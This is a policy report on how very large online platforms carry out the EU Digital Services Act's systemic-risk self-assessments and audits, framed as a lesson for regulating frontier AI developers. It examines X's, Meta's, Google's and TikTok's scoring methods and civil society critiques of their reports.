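# Can mandated self-assessment of systemic risk govern frontier AI developers?

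## What does a duty to assess your own systemic risk require?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 European Union law that regulates online platforms and search engines. Many of its rules, such as those on complaints and advertising, apply to medium-sized platforms, but one part binds only the largest services. That part is based on a self-assessment duty, which legally requires a company to identify, analyse and reduce the risks its own product creates, and to document the work for a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces this part. Each year an outside firm that the company selects and pays audits the company's compliance.

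Suppose a video platform's recommendation system keeps teenagers watching late into the night. Under the DSA, the company that runs the platform is the first to assess that risk. Its engineers know more about the system than anyone outside the company, including how it ranks videos, how long users of each age stay, and what happened when they tried an alternative. But the company earns its money from the hours watched, so it also has the most to gain from a finding that the system is safe.

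Laws in the EU, California and New York now place similar duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These duties are new, but the platforms have had theirs since 2023. The platforms' assessments, audits and disputes with the regulator are the longest record of how such a duty works for a digital product.

### Why legislators leave the first judgement to the company

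The theory behind such duties is older than the platforms. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or a procedure. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan by looking for hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and keeping records.

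Meat safety regulation is one example. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do reveal them, but a plant sometimes has to ship the meat before the results come back. Processing plants also differ so much that no single machine or routine would suit every plant. So from 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required each processor to map its own production line, find the points where it could stop contamination, set a limit for each point, and record whether it stayed within that limit.

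According to Coglianese and Lazer, this approach is attractive under two conditions. The first is that the regulator cannot measure the harm cheaply, which rules out performance standards. The second is that firms differ from each other or change quickly, so any prescribed technology would be wrong for many of them or soon out of date. Large platforms meet both conditions. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes continuing scientific disagreement over how common online disinformation is, whether it changes anyone's political views, and whether fact-checking helps. The platforms include a clothes shop, an encyclopaedia and a video app, which have little in common beyond their size.

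A management-based rule can suit a problem and still not work. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two steps. Planning costs the firm C, and carrying out the plan brings the firm itself a net payoff of M, which is often negative and which it learns only by planning. The expected penalty is P1 for not planning and P2 for planning and then not acting. A firm with a plan carries it out only if M is greater than −P2, meaning that acting costs it less than the expected penalty. It makes a plan only if the payoff it expects from the plan minus the cost of planning, E(M) − C, is greater than −P1.

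Sometimes firms act on what they find mainly because it is in their interest. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but not to adopt them, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found. Coglianese and Lazer think it is more common for a firm to gain neither from looking nor from acting. In that case, the regulator has to check and enforce both.

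They illustrate with a small calculation how enforcement can discourage a firm from looking for problems. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of finding a saving worth $1 million. The search is worth $100,000 on average, and a firm will undertake it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the search also has a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million. The average value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm does better not to look. If the law compels it to look, it still has reason to look carelessly, or to record only the hazards an inspector would have found anyway. It can most easily withhold the hazards that only its own expertise could reveal.

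In the early years of food safety self-assessment, US regulators struggled to check firms' plans. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and in about half of its visits the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspectors read paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review all the plans. A government that chooses self-assessment because it lacks the firms' expertise may still need much of that expertise to check the result.

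Private auditors can fill some of the gap, but they have a reason to please the clients who pay them. The regulator therefore has to ask whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that such strategies can produce good results, but probably not large or reliable enough ones to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

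### One yearly cycle under the DSA

The cycle begins when the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine that has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires this designation. This report calls these services very large platforms. Their special duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. Peers records in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that in August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms.

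By the end of those four months the company must have finished its first risk assessment, and it must repeat the exercise at least once a year. Article 34 requires it to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. The article names four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, consumer protection and the rights of the child;
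- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must weigh the severity and probability of each risk. The preamble suggests asking how many people the harm could reach, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The company must also examine how five features of its business influence the risks: recommender and other algorithmic systems, content moderation, terms and conditions and their enforcement, the selection and display of advertisements, and data handling. It must consider deliberate manipulation, for instance through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. The assessment can cover legal material if it contributes to one of the listed harms. The company must keep the supporting documents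 for at least three years and hand them over on request.

Article 34 does not set a method, a unit of measurement or a threshold for when risk is too high, so the company chooses all three. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* points out that this gives platforms wide discretion over what counts as a risk, and that everyone else in the system then depends on data the platforms produce.

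Annual assessments would miss a dangerous feature launched between them, so Article 34 also requires an assessment before a company deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The company itself has to recognise which planned features qualify. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app from the EU after the Commission opened proceedings over a missing assessment of this kind (Albert, *DSA risk assessment reports*, 2024).

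Article 35 then requires the company to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures against the risks it has found, with particular regard to the measures' effect on fundamental rights. It lists eleven kinds of measure as examples, including changing the design of the service, testing its algorithms, checking users' ages and labelling faked images, but none is compulsory in every case. Because the measures are tied to the risks "identified", a risk that the company overlooks in its assessment has no mitigation measure.

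Article 41 requires the company to have a compliance function separate from the people who run the service. Its officers must make sure the company identifies and reports all the Article 34 risks, and they also organise the audit. The head of the function is a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without its prior approval. This protects the head from product managers but not from the management body, which must itself approve the company's approach to these risks at least once a year.

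The independent audit under Article 37 is also annual, and the company pays for it. The audit firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to in the twelve months after. It may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to set out how it will follow the recommendations. It may decline to follow them, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

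The company does not have to make anything public until it receives the audit report. Article 42 then gives it three months to publish that report, the results of its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and its response to the auditor. It may remove passages that would reveal confidential information, weaken the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users, but it must send regulators the full version with its reasons for each removal.

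The deadlines are cumulative. For a service the Commission designated in August 2026, the latest dates in the first cycle are roughly as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First risk assessment | Company | December 2026 |
| First audit report | Audit firm | December 2027 |
| Response to the auditor's recommendations | Company | January 2028 |
| Publication | Company | March 2028 |

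Readers could thus wait fifteen months for an assessment, and in the first round many waited about that long. Albert found that 19 of the 25 designated services published between 22 November and 4 December 2024, and most of their reports covered the year to August 2023. A few companies released newer assessments, and a Commission representative later said the Commission expects companies to publish their most recent assessment.

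The Commission can enforce this cycle with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a negligent or intentional breach, and up to 1% for supplying misleading information. It can also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case without a fine. If it finds a breach of the special duties, the company must draw up an action plan that includes another independent audit.

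A bad assessment and a weak mitigation measure can both bring a fine of up to 6%, so in Coglianese and Lazer's terms the DSA penalizes failures in both planning and acting. A company weighs the expected penalty, which depends not only on the maximum fine but also on the chance that the Commission detects the failure and can prove it. The Commission has strong powers to inspect premises, question staff and order access to databases and algorithms, but it still has to know where to look. The audit is supposed to help with that.

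### How an audit works

In a DSA audit, an auditor checks whether a company has obeyed each of a long list of legal duties. This differs from the more familiar audit of company accounts, in which an outside accountant checks a firm's figures against settled rules to see whether they give a true picture. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules for DSA audits. It is a supplementary law that the Commission adopted under a power in the DSA.

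An auditor cannot check everything, so the regulation requires reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence that the audit has missed no material error. An error is material if it is large enough to change the conclusion, and the auditor must state that threshold in the report. The auditor may use samples but must choose them without interference from the company and justify their size.

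One of the simpler duties in the DSA is to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which the law doesn't define in hours. The auditor needs audit criteria, the standards for deciding whether the company met the duty. The company must tell the auditor what benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must base the criteria on that information. If the company has decided that timely means within 72 hours, the auditor starts from that benchmark. An auditor who finds that the company met the benchmark, but has reservations about the benchmark itself, records them as a comment and still reaches a positive conclusion.

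Two kinds of evidence can show whether complaints go out on time. The auditor can test the controls, meaning the company's internal checks, by finding out whether a supervisor is assigned to review overdue complaints every week and whether those reviews took place. Or the auditor can test the outcome by measuring how long each complaint in a sample took. Good controls make good outcomes more likely but don't prove them, because a supervisor can hold every weekly review while the backlog grows.

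For every duty, the regulation requires the auditor to test the company's controls and to analyse information bearing on compliance itself, such as records and system logs. Direct tests of compliance, including experiments on an algorithm, are compulsory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The preamble says that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, and its examples include simulated environments, data scraping and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. However, a preamble guides the reading of an EU law but creates no duties of its own. An auditor who has no reasonable doubts and sees no need for direct tests can therefore finish the work without running an experiment on the recommender system.

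For each duty, the auditor's conclusion may be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The overall opinion uses the same three labels, and a single negative conclusion makes it negative. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance either way may give no conclusion but must explain why. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion. Unlike a negative conclusion, it leaves open whether the company complied.

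All this is manageable for complaints, but the regulation applies the same apparatus to Articles 34 and 35, where the auditor must use much more judgement. The auditor must examine how the company identified its risks and weighed their probability and severity, and whether it did both appropriately. The auditor must also examine the company's sources, including its use of scientific evidence, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most exposed to each risk. Finally, the auditor must check whether the company correctly identified the new features that needed an assessment before launch.

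The auditor must review how the company chose its mitigation measures, including its reasons for leaving out any of the eleven kinds that Article 35 lists. The auditor must then decide whether the measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing how the company dealt with the risks before and after it introduced them. To call a measure effective with reasonable assurance, the auditor needs evidence of its effect on the public as well as evidence that the controls are well run. A platform may have a well-run process for labelling false claims about an election without changing what voters believe. The difficulty of getting evidence about public effects was one of the reasons for leaving the assessment to the company.

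## What did platforms write in their risk assessments?

Each company had chosen its own method, so the first published reports differed widely, even in length. Albert found that LinkedIn's was under 40 pages and Snapchat's over 200, while those from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X were about 90 pages each. Google covered five services, including YouTube and its search engine, in one report.

Among the few companies with newer assessments, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), AliExpress and Wikipedia released only their 2024 assessments, while Booking.com, Pinterest and Zalando released 2023 and 2024 together. Google, TikTok and X at first released only their 2023 assessments. Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, attributes the confusion to the Commission, which publicly asked for current assessments on 26 November, after some companies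 had already published their reports. Google and others then published their 2024 assessments too.

TikTok and X visibly blacked out parts of their reports. Bernard, who read the reports on five large platforms for *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (2024), writes that most of TikTok's cuts appear to hide the signals it uses to catch abusers. X cut far more, including many of its content moderation figures, a list of the times it had used crisis measures and, as Sullivan notes, an entire table of enforcement rates by language. Some of the cuts are hard to explain. For example, X blacked out how much less reach a post gets once X restricts it, yet page 8 of its *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) gives the figure as 81%. Most other companies marked no omissions, though outsiders could not tell whether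 regulators had received the same text.

### How a company turns a risk into a number

Google, Meta and X followed the same basic steps, which they took largely from corporate risk management and human rights assessments. They listed the risks, scored each risk's severity and probability as if they had no safeguards (the inherent risk), assessed their safeguards, and stated how much risk was left (the residual risk).

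X published the most detail on how it scored risks. It divided Article 34 into 15 risks, including terrorist content, elections and consumer protection. It scored the probability of each from 1 (may happen within a year) to 5 (happens on X every day). Its severity score combines three ratings, also from 1 to 5, for the gravity of the harm (which X calls "scope"), the number of people affected ("scale") and the difficulty of undoing the harm ("remediability").

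Severity = (0.5 × scope) + (0.4 × scale) + (0.1 × remediability)

Inherent risk = probability × severity

Multiplying the two numbers gives a score from 1 to 25. X calls a score of 20 or more critical, 15 to 19 high, 10 to 14 medium, 5 to 9 low, and anything below 5 negligible. This method gives rare disasters low scores. A catastrophe that may happen once a year scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a daily harm of low severity scores 5 × 2 = 10. X noticed the problem and manually raised the rating of rare but very severe events to "high".

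X rated its safeguards from 1 ("optimised") to 5 ("weak"). It then converted the inherent risk to a level from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical) and multiplied that level by the safeguard rating.

Residual risk = inherent risk level × control score

X's descriptions of the five levels of its control score mostly concern procedure, although X wrote that the score takes account of effectiveness. Safeguards score a 3 when they are "defined, documented, formalised, and repeatable". To score a 1, they also need features such as staff training, regular testing and a focus on continuous improvement. No level requires X to have measured a fall in the harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, found a similar emphasis on policies and processes in the reports on Snapchat and YouTube, although both companies had the internal data to measure outcomes.

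The formula also gives odd results when safeguards are weak. A high risk (level 4) with weak safeguards (5) scores 20, which is critical, as though weak safeguards were worse than none. X's entry for elections and civic discourse comes close to this. Probability and severity are both 4, so the inherent risk is 16. X rated its safeguards "ad-hoc", which is a 4, so the residual risk is 4 × 4, or 16 again, which taken literally means that the safeguards did nothing to reduce the risk.

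X's final ratings were high for two risks (elections and terrorist content), medium for eight and low for five. If X had only wanted to look good, it could have chosen a formula that produced lower scores, or not published the scores.

### Where Meta, Google and TikTok differed

Bernard's comparison shows how much the companies' choices affected what a reader could learn.

| Company | Risks in its first published report | Scored risk before safeguards? | Scores a reader could see |
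| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 122, grouped into 19 problem areas | Yes | Ratings for the problem areas |
| Google | 40 | Yes | No table, only scattered phrases |
| TikTok | A short list close to the wording of Article 34 | No | A priority tier for each risk, with severity and probability described unevenly |
| X | 15 | Yes | All the main scores and the parts of each severity score |

Meta based its risk assessments on its own rules. Most of its 19 problem areas correspond to one or a few of its Community Standards, the rules on what users may post, so a risk in Meta's report is usually a user doing something Meta already forbids. Meta used the same list and nearly the same text for Facebook and Instagram, even though the platforms differ in their users' ages and privacy norms. It must have scored them separately, because the ratings differ in three of the 19 areas.

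Google reused risk statements from its earlier human rights work. As a result, 27 of its 40 risks concern fundamental rights, and almost half concern the design and functioning of its services rather than what users post. Google discussed examples at length, such as gender bias in machine translation, but did not tabulate its results. The YouTube chapter describes a risk as having "one of the higher" ratings but does not give the number. Google gave no indication of the ratings for risks it did not discuss.

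Google also acknowledged that scoring inherent risk was "theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", because it has long had safeguards against all these risks and has no record of its services without them. TikTok avoided this problem by scoring only the risk that remained after its safeguards. That may better reflect what a company can know, but readers can't see how much TikTok assumed its safeguards had reduced each risk. TikTok also rated the severity of most of its risks as "material", a word that isn't on its own severity scale. It qualified some of its probabilities so heavily that Bernard found them difficult to compare.

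TikTok's report explained better than X's how each risk could arise and how it might affect society. It included six case studies and closer looks at particular topics. One of these was a simulation of how TikTok's systems would handle a live-streamed mass shooting, which had happened on other platforms but not yet on TikTok.

Among smaller services, LinkedIn borrowed from environmental impact assessment and asked which wider systems, such as political or security systems, a risk would affect. Wikipedia left out what it regards as its biggest risk, a government blocking the whole site, because it did not consider this a systemic risk in the EU or a clear result of its own design. Sullivan cites this omission to argue that the risk assessments are EU compliance exercises and shouldn't be mistaken for a company's full view of its risks.

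### One risk from definition to mitigation

The assessment of child sexual abuse material in X's 2023 report is one of the easiest to follow, because X printed every score.

X defined the risk as the spread of such material in the EU through the design, functioning or use of its service. It listed five concerns. Circulating an image harms the victim again. Moderators may mistake a minor for an adult, since X allows adult nudity. Predators may seek out images of naked children that are not sexualised, or groom children from anonymous accounts. People may also misuse private messages or Spaces, X's live audio rooms, where X detects this material only reactively. Anyone with an account can confirm that X has these features, but it is much harder to tell whether the list is complete. The list omits the recommendation system, although X concedes earlier in the chapter that its algorithms could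 promote illegal posts before X catches them.

X gave the risk a probability of 5. It scored scope at 4, scale at 5 and remediability at 5, so the weighted severity is 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. X rounded this to 5 and reported an inherent risk of 25. Without rounding, the inherent risk would be 22.5, which is still critical.

A reader can redo this arithmetic but cannot check the numbers that went into it. X defines a 5 for scale as a risk that affects most users of the platform. That seems unlikely for child abuse material, and X gave no figure to support it. X also gave terrorist content a 5 for scope and child abuse material a 4, without explaining why the harm to abused children is less serious.

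X's risk assessment lists many safeguards against child sexual exploitation. X suspends accounts that break its rules on the subject and compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and other companies. Human moderators review every user report of such material. X also works with child protection organisations and runs a portal for police requests. Outsiders can confirm some of the partnerships, and outside researchers can test the detection system. X cited a Stanford study that had found a failure in that system and wrote that such failures occur in "rare cases", but did not give a rate.

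X blacked out nearly all the figures that would show how these safeguards performed. These include the number of accounts it acted against in the first half of 2023, users its detection rules suspended in July, reports it sent to the US centre, and successful appeals. Even the full figures would have been hard to interpret, because a rise in suspensions can mean better detection or more abuse. X also warned that many of its figures were global, while the duty concerns the EU.

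X did publish some figures on hate speech. It reported that less than 0.01% of post views involved hateful language, though this figure depends on what X counts as hateful. It also reported that it had dealt with 54.3% of notices within 24 hours in a monitoring exercise under an EU code of conduct. That figure measures only speed, but because the exercise had other participants, it doesn't depend solely on X's own account.

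X scored the inherent risk of both child abuse material and terrorist content at 25, which is critical and counts as 5 when calculating residual risk. It also labelled its safeguards for both "Defined", which is a 3 on its scale. X scored the safeguards for terrorist content at 3, so the residual risk was 5 × 3 = 15, or high. But it scored those for child abuse material at 2.5, which made the residual risk 12.5, or medium, even though X's own published grid rates a critical risk with "Defined" safeguards as high. The published assessment of child abuse material contains no reason for the lower score. X reasonably asks readers to consider the scores in the context of the whole assessment, but the context that might explain this one is either missing or redacted.

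Finally, X described the remaining risk and its plans to address it. It expected to miss some repeat offenders and worried that people would use generative AI to make or disguise abuse material. The measure it listed specifically for this risk was "continued partnerships and efforts to invest in proactive detection", with two French organisations as examples. It also planned changes for the whole service, such as reducing the number of clicks needed to report a post. X set no target, budget or date for the specific measure, so a reader of the next year's report could not tell whether X had kept its promise. The readable text of its plans for illegal content does not mention live audio, where X had admitted that its detection was only reactive.

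### What changed in the later rounds

By late 2025, many more reports were available to compare. Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive*, an independent collection, lists a 2025 report for all of its 25 services except WhatsApp. Companies also published sooner. Google released its assessment for July 2024 to June 2025 in December 2025, noting that this was earlier than Article 42 required. The published pages still carry a footer marking them as confidential and prepared for the Commission, which suggests that Google released much the same document it had submitted.

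The methods changed less. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) describes the same approach as in the two previous years, now with 42 risks, and concludes that Google's safeguards address the highest inherent risks. X (2025) described its method in three phases instead of four. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, found that no platform he reviewed appeared to be fully open about its data and calculations, and that X still blacked out its moderation figures. He also warned that year-on-year comparisons are unreliable. A topic can disappear from a report because the company stopped the work or because someone shortened the text.

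Many of the changes he did find were in the wording. Google replaced "misinformation" with "misleading information". Meta renamed its "hate speech" risk "hateful conduct" to match its new rules, which it had relaxed in early 2025 to allow more derogatory language, especially about immigrants and trans people. Because Meta defines its risks as users breaking its rules, it can shrink a risk by relaxing the rules, even if people post exactly what they posted before.

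Meta wrote that it had assessed the risks before making the change and had put safeguards in place. Sullivan reports that Meta also sent the Commission an assessment of its planned move from professional fact-checking to user-written notes. The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* states that companies should publish such one-off assessments as well as the annual ones.

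What platforms wrote about protecting minors changed the most. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on how platforms should protect children. It had previously published such guidance only for elections. The guidelines came too late for most of that year's reports. LinkedIn noted that they had appeared while it was writing its report, and argued that it had less to do because its service isn't really for children. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies measured themselves against the guidelines in their 2026 reports. This finding is preliminary, because some of those reports were still missing when they wrote on 1 December and their search tool can overlook passages with unexpected wording.

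According to Scott and Jahangir, Meta said the guidelines were "fully integrated" into its work. Snapchat added two risks to its list: children under 13 getting onto the service, and criminals recruiting minors. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Readers can now compare all three positions with the guidelines, which are public and were not written by the companies. Meta is still assessing itself, but its claim is specific enough for others to dispute.

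Platforms added generative AI to their products faster than they covered it in their reports. X and others had mentioned from the start that it might make old problems worse. Bernard found surprisingly little new about it in the 2025 round, apart from passages on apps that generate fake nude images and scams that imitate public figures. Google was the exception, writing that widely available AI tools affected several of its inherent risks, including fraud, misleading information and child abuse material.

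By 2026 AI appeared throughout the assessments. Google added the risks of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, an online marketplace, wrote that fake reviews had become hard to tell from real ones. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically.

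TikTok disclosed the kind of concrete figure that X blacked out in 2023, but not the total number of AI-generated videos on the platform. Scott and Jahangir could not establish whether the figure covered all of them. TikTok would have labelled about three-quarters of these videos if users had uploaded 100 million, but only 15% if they had uploaded 500 million.

X had a more awkward subject, because its own service includes the chatbot Grok. Its 2026 report acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treated such images as something users bring in from elsewhere. This affects which safeguards look relevant, because a platform can screen and label fakes that users upload, but it can also restrict what its own chatbot generates. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the service (*Commission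 investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). Some of the images may technically have come from outside X, since Grok also has its own website and apps, which AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* describes as beyond the DSA's reach.

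## What did outside readers find missing?

Advocacy groups and academics began publishing reviews of the risk assessments soon after the first reports appeared in late 2024. Most of these reviews focused on the same few social media services.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group is an informal coalition of campaigners, academics and technologists. Its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) concluded that the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X had not adequately assessed the harms of their services. The group looked for useful practices, attention to platform design, verifiable claims, and consultation with outsiders. Two months later, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called the first round an important step towards transparency, but said it neglected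 design and offered few figures on whether safeguards worked.

Two other reviews deal with elections and public debate. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025), written for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, covers the reports on the same six services. Reich and Calabrese found that companies wrote mainly about election disinformation. The two organisations then published *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), which adds LinkedIn and rates the reports from late 2025.

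*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), covers the longest period. It examines how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube treated fundamental rights in their risk assessments between 2023 and 2025. ECNL found five gaps: too little detail on how companies scored each risk, too little care over fundamental rights, missing data, no sign of what consultation had changed, and little attention to the EU's different countries and languages.

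The reviews agree on most points, but their findings are not fully independent. ECNL belongs to the Coordination Group, which drew on ECNL's reading of the first round for its own analysis. Most of the reviewers also campaign for stricter oversight of platforms. Because the reviewers worked from public documents, they could show that a report lacked something but not that the company had never done the work.

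### Misuse or design

Article 34 covers risks from the design and functioning of a service as well as from its use. The reviewers found that companies wrote mostly about use. X's 2024 report described "bad actors" who misuse many platforms, and warned that they "may stay a step ahead". In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) argues that this framing shifts responsibility from the company to the people who abuse its service.

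The explanation a company chooses for a risk affects the remedy. It can respond to a malicious user by looking for that user's posts and removing them, but if the danger is a recommendation system that rewards outrage or keeps children awake, the company has to change the system, which may reduce viewing time.

In its 2023 report, X wrote that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm, but the safeguard it cited was a rule against encouraging suicide or self-harm. As the Coordination Group points out, that rule does little about heavy use. A teenager can scroll for hours without seeing any posts that break it.

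Google did better with YouTube. It named the risk that the service "stimulates behavioural addictions in children" and responded with break and bedtime reminders. It also switched off autoplay in YouTube Kids and on supervised accounts. By contrast, Facebook's 95-page report uses the phrase "problematic use" once, as background to a safeguard. Snapchat devoted seven pages to well-being, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that they dealt largely with content. They did not cover how disappearing messages might encourage overuse, or how contact suggestions might introduce adults to minors.

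Companies were more willing to describe how their design choices reduce risks than how they create them. Meta wrote that it limits the influence of shares and comments on how widely posts about sensitive topics spread, because those signals could expose people to problematic content. This implies that Meta's ranking system can create the risk, but the Coordination Group found no fuller analysis of how. The group contrasts Meta's approach with a leaked internal study, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020, which found that Facebook's own recommendations led to 64% of instances of people joining violent extremist groups.

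X also had its own relevant research. In 2021, when the company was still called Twitter, its researchers compared the algorithmic timeline with a chronological one. The algorithm gave political posts more reach. Across seven countries, mainstream right-wing parties gained at least as much from it as left-wing ones, and often substantially more. X's 2023 risk assessment cites this study as evidence that a causal link between recommender systems and political bias is hard to establish. The study does show that the ranking system changed what people saw, which is a natural starting point for assessing risks to public debate, although it leaves open why right-wing parties often gained more and whether this changed any votes.

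The companies also gave little attention to their business models. ECNL found that YouTube's 2025 discussion of privacy covered other parties' access to users' data but not how YouTube itself profiles people for advertising. What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) found that platforms still did not adequately assess the services through which users earn money from their posts, although the platforms had launched or retired several of these services during the year. Eurochild's *Online platforms risk assessment reports under the DSA fall short* lists beauty filters and popularity counts among the features that companies overlooked.

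### Whether the safeguards work

Even when companies named a design risk, they rarely showed that they had reduced it. Google did not report whether YouTube's reminders lead children to watch less. TikTok presented its screen-time tool as a safeguard without assessing its effect. Documents released in American litigation suggest that TikTok's own staff expected such tools to achieve little.

In 2025 TikTok called its rate of proactive removals "a positive indicator of the efficacy" of its moderation. ECNL objects that readers can't tell from removals alone how much illegal material TikTok missed or how many lawful videos it took down by mistake.

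X reported that between July 2024 and June 2025, users appealed against about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels, which limit how widely a post spreads. About 1% of those appeals succeeded, and X concluded that the labels were roughly 99% accurate. For every 10,000 labelled posts, there would be 200 appeals and two reversals. The 99% therefore covers only the 200 labels that users appealed, and X decided those appeals itself. It leaves out the other 9,800, as well as every post that X should have labelled but didn't. X also used this figure, which covers a single kind of measure, to support a much broader claim that its safeguards were "robust and proactive".

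The Coordination Group set out what it would accept as evidence. For every safeguard, the company would state its criterion for success, how it tested the safeguard, and the result. It would also estimate the effect on the scale, cause or nature of the risk:

- Scale is the number of people who encounter the harmful material, and how often.
- Cause is the share of those encounters that comes from the platform's recommendations or design, as opposed to a user's own choice.
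- Nature covers how severe the encounters are and how far they are concentrated among vulnerable people.

For a screen-time tool, the group wants to know how many teenagers use it and whether it reduces unwanted or excessive use. Companies should be able to produce some of these numbers without new research programmes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that Snapchat and Instagram already survey their users, and recommends that risk assessments include aggregated results from product design experiments.

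### Outsiders, countries and languages

The preamble to the DSA encourages companies to consult independent experts and the groups their services affect. The Coordination Group and two allied networks include nearly 200 organisations and researchers. According to the group, no company consulted any of them while preparing the first assessments. Some members met the companies at two industry forums, but the group says these did not allow a substantive exchange.

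Companies did list other contacts, so the group's experience does not prove that they consulted nobody, but it is less clear what they learned. In its 2025 report, TikTok mentioned taking part in RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights, but did not explain what it learned there. ECNL found that X consulted mostly governments and law enforcement that year, and listed only a few civil society organisations.

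Companies were similarly vague about differences within the EU. TikTok wrote in 2025 that where risks are local or languages differ, it "takes these into consideration", but did not explain which risks it meant or where they arise. Its 2023 report had included case studies on Spain and France. X's October 2025 transparency report, a separate document on content moderation, showed that it had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. ECNL wanted companies to go beyond counting moderators and assess whether speakers of some languages face greater risks. It also asked about widely spoken languages without official EU status, such as Arabic, Catalan and Romani.

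An assessment that treats the EU as one place can hide the fact that a safeguard is missing in almost every member country. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders on YouTube for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful material on the subject. According to the Coordination Group, the study also found that YouTube showed panels linking to crisis services in only two of the 27 EU countries.

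### Claims that outsiders cannot check

TikTok and YouTube each made a claim about fundamental rights that readers cannot check. In 2025 TikTok reported that it had "assessed residual risk to be Medium in Year 3" for fundamental rights as a whole. It listed five rights as the most relevant, but did not score them separately or explain how it reached the overall rating. YouTube wrote that it had checked its list of risks against every article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but did not publish the details.

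Article 40 of the DSA also gives researchers a right to request platform data to study systemic risks. In *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, Broughton Micova (2024) expected the first reports to be most useful for deciding what data to request. But in May 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that researchers still had considerable difficulty getting data. ECNL doubts that better access would be enough, because few civil society groups can analyse internal data and platforms often obstruct or refuse requests. It wants companies to put the evidence in their reports. That seems reasonable for routine figures, such as how often a safeguard fails, but researchers would still need direct access to investigate risks that a company has not thought of or would prefer not to measure.

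### What improved between rounds

Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy judged the reports of late 2025 against four benchmarks. They asked whether a company examined its own design as a source of risk, whether it looked beyond elections to public debate generally, whether outsiders could assess its safeguards, and whether it was open about its teams and consultations. They used a five-point scale: very weak, weak, limited, strong and very strong.

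| Company | Design | Breadth of public debate | Evidence on safeguards | Teams and consultation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

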